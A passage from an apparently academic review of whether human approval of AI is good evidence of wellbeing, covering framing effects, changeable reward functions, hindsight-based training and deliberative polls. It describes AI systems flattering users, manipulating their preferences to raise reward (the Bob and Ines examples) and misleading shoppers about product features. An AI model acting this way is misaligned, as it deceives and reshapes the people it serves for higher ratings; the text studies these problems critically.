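The wording of the question also mattered. In a second study, the team asked raters to compare replies that AI had revised. Raters ranked revised human replies first overall, but revised GPT-4o replies first for long-term benefit. This isn't a failure of the frame condition, because the two questions are about different things. But a company still has to choose which one to ask, and its choice could change the assistant it trains.

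### Choosing to defer

Some people may also approve of handing decisions over because that is what they want. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They don't regard deference as a problem in itself. Adults sometimes choose relationships in which somebody else has authority, and few people who rely on satellite navigation feel diminished because they can't steer by the stars.

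A woman who has agonised for a week over a difficult email may be delighted to let an assistant write it. If she reads the draft, thinks it says what she means and sends it, the assistant has helped her act on her values, even if she wrote none of the words. A critic who counts this as a loss of independence would have to explain how it differs from having her sister write the email. Huang and colleagues' design code also allows such choices, since an informed adult can override its defaults.

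The case is weaker when people don't realise they are being flattered. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and Rathje and colleagues found that people considered agreeable chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. Although people can knowingly choose flattery, someone who believes a flattering chatbot is impartial has not done so, and her approval of its advice depends on that mistaken belief.

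The users who sent Claude's drafts and then said "it wasn't me" are a different case. They knew Claude had written the messages because they had asked it to, but they later regretted sending them. If they had given a thumbs-up before sending, it would have looked the same as one from the woman who was glad to have her email written.

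## Formal tests that require agreement across frames and over time

If a user sends a message Claude wrote for her and regrets it an hour later, her two judgements of the message conflict. One cautious response is to trust a preference only where all of a person's judgements agree. Economists have worked out how to apply this test when the same choice is framed in different ways, and AI researchers have tried to apply it to people who change over time.

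### Agreement across frames

Economists traditionally infer what is better for people from what they choose. If you take tea when you could have had coffee, they conclude that tea is better for you. This inference fails if you take whichever cup is nearer, because you then choose tea on some days and coffee on others.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to save the part of the inference that still works. They define x as better than y for you, written x P* y, if you never choose y when x is available, in any frame.

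Suppose Ines can spend Tuesday evenings at a choir or with her AI companion. A researcher offers her this choice several times, varying the default, the order of the options and the wording. If she sometimes picks the choir and never the companion, the choir is better for her by this definition. If she also picks the companion even once, perhaps because it was the default, the definition ranks neither above the other.

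This standard is demanding, but it never overrules a choice. If you would pick an option from a set in any frame that counts, nothing else in that set ranks above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other rule with this property leaves more pairs of options unranked.

The rankings also never form a cycle, even when your choices do. Suppose you would pick an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. A trader could charge you a little for each swap until you ran out of money. If you would pick the apple when offered all three, the definition ranks the apple above the banana and the banana above the cherry. It leaves the apple and the cherry unranked because you would choose each of them in some situation where the other was available.

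The definition requires agreement in every frame, so a new frame can remove a ranking but can't reverse it. If Ines has always picked the choir over the companion, a company that designs a more tempting screen can at most stop the definition from ranking the choir first. As long as her old choices still count, the company can't use her new ones to show that the companion is better for her.

Inconsistent choices can easily leave options unranked, though. Bernheim and Rangel admit that if researchers counted every conceivable situation, people's choices might be too inconsistent to serve as a guide. They therefore allow researchers to exclude some situations, such as those that confuse or manipulate people, and would like them to justify the exclusions by objective criteria. The ranking depends heavily on who chooses the exclusions, since a company could rank the companion first by excluding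 every screen except its own tempting one.

### Is the starting point a frame?

Before applying the definition, a researcher has to separate frames from features of the options. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision for you. A red car is still red if a friend picks it for you, so colour is a feature of the car. A number you happened to see just before choosing affects how you choose but has nothing to do with the car, so it is a frame.

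This test gives a mixed result for the experience machine. If people stay where they are just because staying is the default, the starting point is a frame. But someone who leaves De Brigard's machine may lose everyone she has ever known, and she would lose them even if a friend made the decision. That loss is part of the option itself, so a researcher who treats the whole starting point as a frame will discard some sound judgements.

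The time of a choice is harder to classify. On Monday, Ines may want to go to the choir the next day, but on Tuesday she may want to stay in. You could trust Monday's choice because she was not yet tempted, or Tuesday's because by then she knew how tired she was. Bernheim and Rangel think choices alone can't show which to trust, so they treat the time of choice as a frame and accept that the definition may not rank either option above the other.

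Even a clear ranking is limited evidence of wellbeing. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that choices deserve respect "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". Bernheim later said the framework defines welfare by choice rather than wellbeing, and argued that measuring wellbeing directly raises serious conceptual difficulties. He may be right about the difficulties, but defining welfare by choice doesn't show that what people choose is good for them. The ranking meets the frame condition for the frames it covers, but it doesn't address the tracking condition. If Ines believed a false rumour that the choir was cruel to newcomers, she might pick the companion in every frame. The companion would then rank higher, unless a researcher knew about the rumour and excluded those choices.

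### Estimating who ignores the frame

The definition also requires more information than most surveys collect. A researcher must know what Ines would choose in each frame, but most people answer a question only once. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, avoid this problem by studying groups rather than individuals.

In Goldin and Reck's example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data for advertising. When customers have to opt in, 40 per cent allow it, compared with 65 per cent when they have to opt out. Customers who choose against the default would presumably make the same choice if the default were reversed. So 40 per cent would allow it under either policy, 35 per cent would refuse under either, and the remaining 25 per cent follow the default. Goldin and Reck call the first two groups consistent. Of these consistent customers,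 53 per cent (40 out of 75) prefer to share their data.

More generally, let *p* be the share of people who choose an option when the frame favours the alternative, and *q* the share who choose it when the frame favours it. Then:

Share of consistent choosers who prefer the option = p / (p + 1 − q)

This usually differs from the average of *p* and *q*. People who follow the frame support each option half the time, so averaging pulls the result towards 50 per cent. Goldin and Reck point out that this pull could change the outcome of a referendum if officials randomly gave voters one of two wordings of the question and the proposal needed more than a simple majority.

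### The experience machine as a worked example

The following calculation is only an illustration, because the surveys don't meet its assumptions. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 83.5 per cent of students chose reality in Nozick's scenario, so 16.5 per cent chose the machine against the default. In the version of De Brigard's story where real life is nothing like the life the person has had so far, 41 per cent would leave the machine.

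If both groups came from the same population and had the same options, 41 per cent of people would choose reality from either starting point, 16.5 per cent would choose the machine from either, and the other 42.5 per cent would follow the frame. Of the 57.5 per cent who choose consistently, 71 per cent (41 out of 57.5) prefer reality. Averaging the shares who chose reality in the two groups, 83.5 and 41 per cent, gives only 62 per cent.

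De Brigard's other versions give different results:

| Life outside the machine | Would leave | Follow the frame | Consistent choosers who prefer reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 54% | 29.5% | 77% |
| Nothing like life so far | 41% | 42.5% | 71% |
| A maximum-security prison | 12.5% | 71% | 43% |
| A multimillionaire artist's life in Monaco | 50% | 33.5% | 75% |

A comfortable majority favors reality in three of the versions and the machine in the prison version. We can't use the formula to decide which result to believe, but Goldin and Reck's assumptions help explain why they differ.

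The calculation assumes that the frame changes which option people choose without changing which they prefer. The paper contrasts this with someone who chooses hot chocolate over ice cream in winter and the reverse in summer. Her preference changes with the season, so the season is not a frame. Prison has a similar effect, because the students who refused Nozick's machine were keeping an ordinary life, while those who left De Brigard's were going to a cell. You can consistently prefer an ordinary life to the machine and the machine to prison. The calculation gives 71 per cent as the share of people who follow the frame in the prison version, but many of them may simply dislike prison.

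The people who see each frame must also be comparable, as they would be if a researcher assigned them at random. Weijers and De Brigard surveyed different groups of students, and De Brigard's margin of error was about 20 points. The 41 per cent who would leave could therefore be from 21 to 61 per cent. That uncertainty alone would put the estimate of 71 per cent between 56 and 79 per cent.

The method also assumes that making an option the default doesn't put anyone off it. But some people may enjoy a change, and would enter the machine from reality but leave it if already inside. Suppose 10 per cent of people are like this. The 41 per cent who would leave then include 31 per cent who consistently prefer reality, and the 16.5 per cent who would enter include only 6.5 per cent who consistently prefer the machine. Reality's share of consistent choosers is then 31 out of 37.5, or 83 per cent.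 Goldin and Reck show that ignoring such people always pulls the estimate towards 50 per cent, so if the other assumptions held, the estimate of 71 per cent would be a minimum.

Finally, the method assumes that consistent choosers pick what they prefer. This assumption fails if a mistake affects both frames in the same way. A student who keeps worrying that the machine will break down may refuse to enter it and, if already inside, want to leave. The formula counts her as preferring reality, although she may only fear a breakdown. Many of the reasons Weijers's students gave for refusing were of this kind, so agreement between frames would not make all of their refusals good evidence of what they prefer.

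### What about those who follow the frame?

Even if all the assumptions held, the 71 per cent figure would apply only to the consistent choosers. The share of the whole population that prefers reality could then be anywhere from 41 per cent, if everyone who follows the frame actually prefers the machine, to 83.5 per cent, if they all prefer reality. Without the assumption that making an option the default pushes nobody away from it, the range widens to between 24.5 and 100 per cent.

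Goldin and Reck give good reasons to doubt that people who follow the frame want the same things as those who don't. People may ignore a default because they care a lot about the decision. In data on workplace pensions, employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer joining the plan, so an estimate based only on consistent employees would have understated how many people wanted a pension.

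One solution is to adjust for observable differences, such as age or education. Another is to make some people more sensitive to the frame without changing what they want. Goldin and Reck suggest asking a random half of participants to memorise a ten-digit number before they choose. By comparing the two halves, a researcher can estimate the preferences of people who ignore the frame only when they have attention to spare. The researcher would still have to guess the preferences of people who would follow the frame whether or not they had memorised a number.

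### From frames to selves

Agreement across frames is closely related to agreement among different versions of a person. Bernheim and Rangel imagine that each frame activates a different self, with its own score for every option. If each self always picks the option it scores highest, and every set of options can appear in every frame, then x is better than y by their definition exactly when every self scores x higher than y.

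The condition about options often fails when one self replaces another over time. A mother no longer has the options she had before becoming a parent, so we can't observe how her new self would make the old choice. AI adds a further problem, because an assistant that talks to someone every day can influence which self comes next.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start with a Markov decision process, a standard description of an AI making a series of decisions. It lists the situations that could arise, the actions available to the AI, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and a reward function that scores every step. The AI looks for the way of acting with the highest expected total score.

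Carroll and colleagues let the reward function, which is normally fixed, depend on the person's cognitive state, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change that state. Her reward function in any one state can be used to score any step, including steps that happen when she is in a different state. For example, she can object now to an AI feeding her conspiracy theories next year, even if she would enjoy them by then.

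Their main example is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. At each step, the original Bob scores being left alone at 10 and seeing conspiracy theories at −100. The converted Bob scores being left alone at −100 and seeing conspiracy theories at 100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, leaving him alone for three steps totals 30. Showing him conspiracy theories totals 100, because he scores the first step at −100 and the next two at 100 each, so an AI that maximises this total will convert him.

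Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer could give the AI:

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The current self's, at every step | The AI may create a self who is easier to please |
| Final reward | The last self's | The AI can ignore what earlier selves wanted |
| Initial reward | The first self's | The AI may hold someone to wants she would otherwise outgrow |
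| Natural shifts reward | Those of the selves she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on those selves, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current self's, but the AI must not alter how she changes | The AI may be able to do very little |
| Myopic reward | The current self's, looking only one step ahead | The AI overlooks long-term harm |
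| Privileged reward | Those of a self the developer considers correct | The developer has to choose and defend that self |
| ParetoUD | All her possible selves' | The AI may have to do nothing |

The objectives all risk either unwanted influence or excessive caution. Carroll and colleagues think training on human feedback is most like the final-reward objective, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. The comparison is rough because it depends on what counts as a step and who gives the feedback, but it fits the evidence on sycophancy well.

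Relying only on the initial self can also go wrong. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he does, he hates it. An AI that used only his initial scores would encourage him to keep writing poetry for the rest of his life.

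Developers also can't solve the problem just by changing how far ahead the AI plans. An AI that plans only a step ahead can't carry out a slow campaign to change someone's politics, but it may still show her clickbait because it ignores the trust it will lose later. An AI that plans further ahead can take the lost trust into account, but it can also carry out the slow campaign.

Real-time reward can even favour a change that no self wants. Suppose Ines scores an ordinary evening at 5 and an evening of flattery at 0. After an evening of flattery, she would score an ordinary evening at 25 and more flattery at 20, until an ordinary evening restored her original scoring. Both selves prefer ordinary evenings, but an AI that keeps flattering her will soon get 20 points a night instead of the 5 it would get from ordinary evenings, only because she scores more generously.

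A defender of real-time reward could say that if the selves' scores are on the same scale, the flattered Ines is better off. Carroll and colleagues doubt that we can compare different selves' scores so easily. They also think an AI should respect a judgement on which all of someone's selves agree.

### Three verdicts on one companion

The invented scores below show how the objectives can disagree about Ines's companion. Without the companion, she would stay as she is and spend her time with people. The AI could instead draw her into a life with the companion, which would change her preferences.

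| | Life with people | Life with an AI companion |
|---|---|---|
| Ines's scores now | 6 | 1 |
| Ines's scores after the AI has changed her | 2 | 9 |

If the final self's approval counts, the AI should change Ines, because the changed Ines rates her life with the companion a 9, while the unchanged Ines rates her life with people a 6. If the initial self's approval counts, the AI should leave her alone, because she now rates life with the companion a 1 and life with people a 6. Under unanimity, neither life ranks above the other, because the current Ines prefers life with people and the changed Ines prefers life with the companion.

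Which option earns more real-time reward depends on the AI's time horizon. Suppose the change takes three months and Ines gives one score a month. Over six months with the companion, she gives three scores of 1 and three of 9, for a total of 30, compared with 36 for six months with people. Over a year, the totals are 84 with the companion and 72 with people. The break-even point is eight months, so a company that expected its customers to stay longer than that would have a reason to tolerate their early complaints.

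An AI still has to do something when a person's possible selves disagree about which life is better. Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD rule compares each possible way of acting with doing nothing, and allows only those that every possible self considers at least as good as doing nothing. If several pass, it rules out any that some self considers worse than another passing option and no self considers better. In Ines's case, only doing nothing passes, so she stays with people.

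But suppose the AI has already changed Ines, and doing nothing now means letting her keep the companion. The rule also forbids helping her return to people, because that would lower the changed self's score from 9 to 2. Both selves' scores are the same as before, but the rule now leaves her with the companion. Although it was meant to avoid taking sides, it favours the status quo. If people's possible selves disagreed in this way about an experience machine, the rule would likewise keep them wherever they started, inside the machine or in reality.

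### When unanimity gets in the way

Unanimity can also block changes that most of us would welcome. Suppose Tom, a bored 14-year-old, gives a life without books a 6 and a life full of them a 1. A good school would turn him into someone who gives the first life a 2 and the second a 9. These scores are the same as Ines's, so if doing nothing means letting Tom avoid books, ParetoUD forbids an AI tutor from changing him, just as it forbids the companion from changing her.

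Carroll and colleagues use a similar pair of examples. Diana is lying on the couch, too tired to want a workout, but she would be glad of one if her AI personal trainer nudged her into it. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but not to convert Bob, and no rule that uses only the scores and the effects of the AI's actions can do both.

You could object that the model must have left out an important difference between the cases, since Bob may have fallen for false claims while Diana just feels better after exercise. Carroll and colleagues accept that more information could separate the cases, but they doubt that a developer could identify everything relevant and get people to express it reliably as scores. Their doubt is a strong argument against expecting one formula to work everywhere, but a developer can still treat exercise and conspiracy theories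 differently.

Unanimity still permits some influence. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. All of Taylor's possible selves think staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. Similarly, if Tom already wanted to become a reader and gave a life full of books a 7, both his selves would prefer that life to one without books, so the tutor could help him become a reader.

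The rule may become more cautious as AI becomes more persuasive, because it lets every self that the AI could bring about veto a change. If a more persuasive AI could turn Tom into someone who despised education, that self could block the tutor even if Tom would never become him. A developer could exclude such selves, but would then have to decide which of Tom's possible selves deserve a veto.

### Preferences about preference change

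People also care about how their preferences change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish meta-preferences, about what preferences to have, from preference-change preferences, about how to acquire them. Someone who has racist instincts but wishes she didn't has a meta-preference. If she would welcome a friend's arguments against those instincts but not a subliminal message, she also has a preference-change preference.

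This helps to distinguish Tom from Ines. Tom may dislike books but accept that a teacher can fairly try to interest him in them. Ines might be happy for the companion to win her over by being good company, but object if it did so by making her feel guilty whenever she logged off. The scores for the two ways of life don't reflect these attitudes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people in their model can't directly score a change from one self to another, and suggest adding a way to do so.

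Franklin and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that covert influence undermines autonomy because it keeps people from correctly understanding why they want what they want. By this standard, learning and deliberately shaping your own character are acceptable, but manipulation and induced addiction are not. This standard is useful because outsiders can often check it. For example, a regulator could examine whether an app hides its cancel button without deciding whether the app's users live well.

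But people may have no settled view about how their preferences should change, or their view may depend on how the question is worded. An AI could also influence that view. After a year with a companion that often sulks, Ines may think sulking is a normal part of friendship. Her approval of how she changed would then depend on the change itself, much as the changed Ines's 9 does.

It is also unclear how much weight these preferences should have. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, a music app should not remove a man's favourite songs just because he vaguely wishes he liked opera. Their paper is a call for research and doesn't offer a way to measure meta-preferences or settle conflicts between them.

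### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in practice. They argue that AI will inevitably shape what people want, so developers should set limits on how it does so. They would have an AI try to improve a person's wellbeing while respecting five constraints:

| Constraint | What it requires of the AI |
|---|---|
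| Inner coherence | Limit the conflict it creates between someone's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values |
| Reflective endorsement | Avoid outcomes that she will reject when she looks back |
| Bounded influence | Limit how far and how fast it changes her preferences |
| Epistemic integrity | Avoid increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants |

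The reflective endorsement constraint would not protect Ines, because Kanwal and Tran judge it by the person's final preferences, and the changed Ines prefers the companion by 9 to 2. On its own, the constraint has the same weakness as final reward.

Bounded influence, which limits how much an AI may change a person's preferences, might protect Ines. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between a person's preferences with the AI and her preferences under some baseline, such as having no AI. One simple measure adds up the sizes of the changes in her scores. Ines's score for people falls by 4 and her score for the companion rises by 8, for a total of 12. A limit of 5 would prohibit the companion from changing her this much.

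The same limit would stop Tom's tutor, because his scores also change by 12. Kanwal and Tran therefore choose a different baseline for education, such as a human tutor. An AI then counts as having no influence if it changes Tom as a human tutor would have. This is sensible, but the moral judgment now depends largely on the choice of baseline. For the companion, the baseline could be having no AI or having a good human friend, and a good friend might well have taken Ines to the choir.

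Kanwal and Tran want this constraint to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits how far the person is from the baseline at each moment. It would therefore stop even a very gradual change once the person had moved far enough from the baseline, although people might reasonably worry less about a change that took ten years than one that took a weekend.

Epistemic integrity better distinguishes the two cases. A good tutor leaves Tom with fewer false beliefs, while a companion that told Ines her colleagues disliked her might leave her with more. But a companion could also change her without saying anything false, by being available at eleven at night when her friends are asleep.

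Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they leave much undecided, including the limits themselves, the baseline and how to measure disagreement within a person. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Their proposal is a sketch, and they don't test it on people or on an AI system.

It also leaves the tracking problem unsolved. The AI is supposed to improve a person's true wellbeing, which Kanwal and Tran take to include objective flourishing and getting what she wants. They acknowledge that an AI can't observe this directly and must estimate it from behaviour, feedback and language. If Ines's feedback depends on how the app asks for it, the estimate may be biased in the same way, and an AI could respect all five constraints while aiming at something other than her true wellbeing.

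## Whether delay, information and reflection make endorsement more reliable

People often approve of things in a hurry. They rate an AI's reply seconds after reading it, or decide whether to spend their life in an experience machine after reading one paragraph about it. A defender of endorsement can accept that such verdicts are unstable and still trust more considered ones. Ines's approval of her companion should count for more once she has seen how it affects her life, knows what else she could have had, and has talked it over with people who disagree with her.

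### Rating advice after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to build delay into the training of AI assistants. Someone who rates advice straight away has to guess how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess. If a shopping assistant falsely says a cheap television has 8K resolution, a customer who hasn't switched it on yet will probably give a good rating. Training on such ratings rewards the assistant for making customers optimistic.

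In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the evaluator sees the outcome before giving a rating. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy. A second AI model then works out what happens, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed. The evaluator, also an AI model in this work, then judges which of two stores served the customer better. Because the second model doesn't rely on the assistant's promises, the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating, even if the second model sometimes gets the outcome wrong.

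Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants on 200 people. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the assistant about features and prices before deciding whether to buy. Everyone rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback with hindsight |
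|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $1,860 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

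The two assistants received almost identical immediate ratings, so a company that looked only at these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant. Yet people who used the first assistant did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Higher immediate ratings tended to go with better purchases among people who used the second assistant, but there was no detectable relationship among those who used the first. Quick approval may therefore be fairly good evidence of benefit while an assistant is honest, but poor evidence once training has taught it to mislead.

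This was an easy case for hindsight. The researchers chose the requirement, a single fact showed whether the purchase met it, and nobody had to use the television. Even so, the method could miss a false claim. In one simulated conversation, an assistant trained with hindsight told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model had them too. The customer learned only about the dishwasher she bought, which did have adjustable racks, so she had no reason to complain. Ines would have the same difficulty after a year with her companion, because she would know how that year went but not how it would have gone without the companion.

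### When the outcome changes the judge

Some consequences take much longer to appear than the fault in a bad purchase. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that developers rely too heavily on people's immediate preferences and neglect how repeated use affects those people. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists, whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. A specialist who rated the AI after each case could have been satisfied every time. Denton and colleagues want developers to use signals that cover whole conversations and periods of days, months and years.

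Their paper is a review of existing research, and the evidence is mixed. For example, companions can ease chronic loneliness in people who already have a moderate social network, but other users become dependent on their companions.

Developers would also have to choose the right long-term signal. Denton and colleagues point out that recommendation systems moved from counting clicks to measuring whether users kept coming back, a measure that can reward addiction. Changes in someone's life are also hard to trace to a particular behaviour of an AI. If Ines is less lonely in December than in January, the cause could be her AI companion, a new colleague or a better flat.

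Liang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect longer hindsight to help. Suppose a rater sees what happens for *N* steps after a conversation, and later steps count for less by a factor γ each time. If the benefit at each step lies between *r*_min and *r*_max, the error in comparing two ways of acting is at most:

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and benefits range from 0 to 1, the maximum error is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 with 20 steps of hindsight, and about 0.05 with 50.

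The proof assumes that the person's preferences stay the same. That is reasonable for televisions, since owning one rarely changes whether you want 8K resolution, but much less reasonable for a companion. Denton and colleagues cite research suggesting that sycophantic AI makes human company feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. If this happened to Ines, she might rate her companion highly after a year partly because it had made human company less satisfying. Waiting another year would give her more information, but it would also give the companion more time to change her. Her approval could still be reasonable, as the later gladness of Harman's young mother was.

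One remedy is to ask Ines at the start what would count as success, such as making two friends by spring, and later check whether it happened. The companion can't influence a standard she set before using it. But if she discovers that she likes solitude, the check would measure her against a goal she has outgrown, as with Derek and his poetry.

Denton and colleagues recognise that this raises the problem of paternalism, and say developers should state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values. Laukkonen and colleagues favour letting users choose. Some people could authorise an AI to hold them to their longer-term goals, while others could pick one that simply follows instructions. Giving Ines this choice is fairer to her than letting a company set her goals, but her choice is itself an endorsement, and she would have to make it before she knew how either AI would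 affect her.

### An adviser who has lived every life

A judge who has seen only one outcome might do better if she knew all the possible outcomes. In *Facts and Values* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for you is what a fully informed and perfectly rational version of you would want you to want in your actual position. Philosophers call this an ideal-adviser theory.

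Railton's best-known illustration, from *Moral Realism* (1986), is Lonnie, a miserable traveller who craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead. Railton asks what this informed adviser would want for Lonnie rather than for himself, because someone who knew everything would have different needs. He wouldn't need a map, for example, even if Lonnie needed one badly.

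The theory allows people to be wrong about their own good without handing the decision to somebody with different values. But as David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), it is hard to explain how the adviser could learn what every possible life is like. Reading descriptions would not be enough, because some experiences are hard to understand until you have had them. If the adviser lived the lives one after another, the earlier ones would affect her experience of the later ones. For example, part of living an Amish life may be knowing little about what other ways of life offer, and someone who had already lived several of them could not experience that.

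The adviser could forget each life before starting the next, then recover all the memories at the end. But she would still have to compare the lives from one final point of view, which might be better suited to judging some lives than others. Connie Rosati raised a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Rosati argued that you can appreciate a life from the inside only if you have the character and concerns of the person living it, and nobody can have every character at once. She also doubted that someone transformed by so much information would still have the authority to speak for you.

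Boris, the stranger in Weijers's survey, has spent half his life in reality and half on an experience machine, but knowing the truth limits how well he can judge between them. Being on the machine includes believing that your friends are real, and Boris can now remember that belief but can't share it. He may remember his wedding on the machine as a happy day and also as a day when nobody else was there. If he forgot the truth so that he could enjoy the memory as he enjoyed the day itself, he could no longer compare the two lives.

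A hedonist would tell Boris to judge the wedding by how it felt and ignore what he has learned since. A critic of hedonism would reply that what he has learned is the most important fact about the wedding. They disagree about whether Boris was a better judge at the wedding or is a better judge now, so his verdict can't settle their dispute.

These objections are strong against a perfect adviser but much weaker against ordinary good advice. Lonnie only needs to know that he is dehydrated. Ines doesn't need to live every possible life to benefit from learning that her companion has been inventing stories about her colleagues.

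### What humanity would want if it knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole. He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. The AI would predict the results of this reflection without waiting for us to do it.

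In a simple case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that cares about what Fred wants would take his mistake into account. Larger corrections would change people's values as well as their beliefs. Yudkowsky used "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now, and "spread" for cases where nobody can predict which way her wishes would go.

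The proposal is called "coherent" because the AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed strongly enough. It would need less agreement to refrain from acting than to act. Like requiring unanimity among a person's possible selves, this protects people from changes that many of them would reject, but it may give little guidance if reflection leads them to different conclusions.

Nobody has carried out such an extrapolation, so we don't know how far people would agree. The result could also depend on the procedure. Someone who first learns how pleasant life on the machine would be might end up with different values from someone who first learns what it is to lose a real friend. Yudkowsky replies that the AI should extrapolate our wishes as we would wish them to be extrapolated. That avoids imposing a programmer's favourite method, but our wishes about the method could also depend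 on framing.

### Before and after a discussion of AI glasses

Researchers can observe a modest version of this idea in deliberative polls. Organisers survey a representative sample of the public, provide balanced briefing materials, arrange small-group discussions and sessions with experts, and then repeat the survey. In November 2025, Meta organised a deliberative poll with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) about AI glasses, which Meta sells. The 319 American participants considered what the glasses should record and who should make the rules.

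| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Opposition before | Opposition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses always process the surroundings and decide what to capture | 18.2% | 16.0% | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| Glasses choose what to capture but ask permission | 41.3% | 46.0% | 29.4% | 32.9% |
| Wearer controls processing and capture | 72.5% | 85.5% | 8.5% | 3.4% |
| No rules for using glasses in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | 47.9% | 64.5% |
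| Workplaces and schools decide about use there | 62.7% | 80.4% | 20.6% | 8.5% |

Discussion mostly strengthened the leading view. Opposition to fully automatic capture rose by 18 points, but support for it fell by only about two. Most of the rise was matched by a drop in the share of people who had no opinion or were in the middle. Deliberation may therefore have helped people form a view more often than it changed one they already held.

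The participants also answered the questions about capture for a future ten years away in which many people wear AI glasses. After deliberating, 82.6 per cent wanted the wearer to be in control then, close to the 85.5 per cent who wanted it now. Support for automatic capture was about 16 per cent in both cases. It is encouraging that imagining a different status quo hardly changed these answers. But the answers for the present and the future were already fairly similar before the discussion, so deliberation doesn't explain the similarity. People may also have matched their answers to be consistent, and imagining a world full of AI glasses is very different from living in one.

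Participants learned more about terminology than about how AI works. The share who could define a hallucination (a confident falsehood from a language model) rose from 38 to 55 per cent, while the share who knew what data such models use rose only from 12 to 13 per cent.

A control group took both surveys without deliberating, but the published results compare it with the participants only before the event. Some of the changes could therefore have come from the news or from answering the questions twice. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes an October 2025 poll that compared its results with control groups, which better isolates the effect of discussion.

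The organisers' choice of questions also matters. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials on the glasses, but the published proposals were about how people should use the glasses and who should decide. None would have kept the glasses off the market. One in five participants agreed that the AI-moderated discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. In all ten national samples from Meta's forums since 2023, more people said after deliberating than before that AI had a positive impact on their lives. They may have learned about real benefits, or the events may have given those benefits more attention than a critic of Meta would have.

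Deliberation can also show what people's approval depends on. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum of 503 people in the United States and India on AI agents, which act on users' behalf. Participants were cautious about medical and financial uses but more open to them if the agent had to get approval before finalising an action. A developer can learn more from that condition than from a yes or no.

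### Does reflection bring people together?

If reflection uncovers what people have most reason to want, we might expect people who start far apart to move closer together. A report by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) on an earlier forum about chatbots provides some evidence of this. Where people who had used ChatGPT differed from those who hadn't, the gap generally narrowed after discussion, and both groups changed their views.

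People who agree after deliberating together may have learned from each other, but they may also have conformed, or been influenced by the same briefing. A more demanding test would be to give separate groups the same facts in different orders, with arguments from different authors, and see whether they reach similar conclusions. Long familiarity with a question doesn't guarantee stable answers, since even professional philosophers contradict themselves about the experience machine.

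Most people who want to think something over can't consult a panel of experts, but many can ask a chatbot. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether talking to a chatbot changes opinions in similar ways to a deliberative poll. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six AI models, either about policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls or, in the control group, about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain support in these conversations too, and the control group showed no such pattern.

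Earlier deliberative polls made people's views less spread out and narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The AI conversations did neither, and the spread of views increased, though not significantly more than in the control group.

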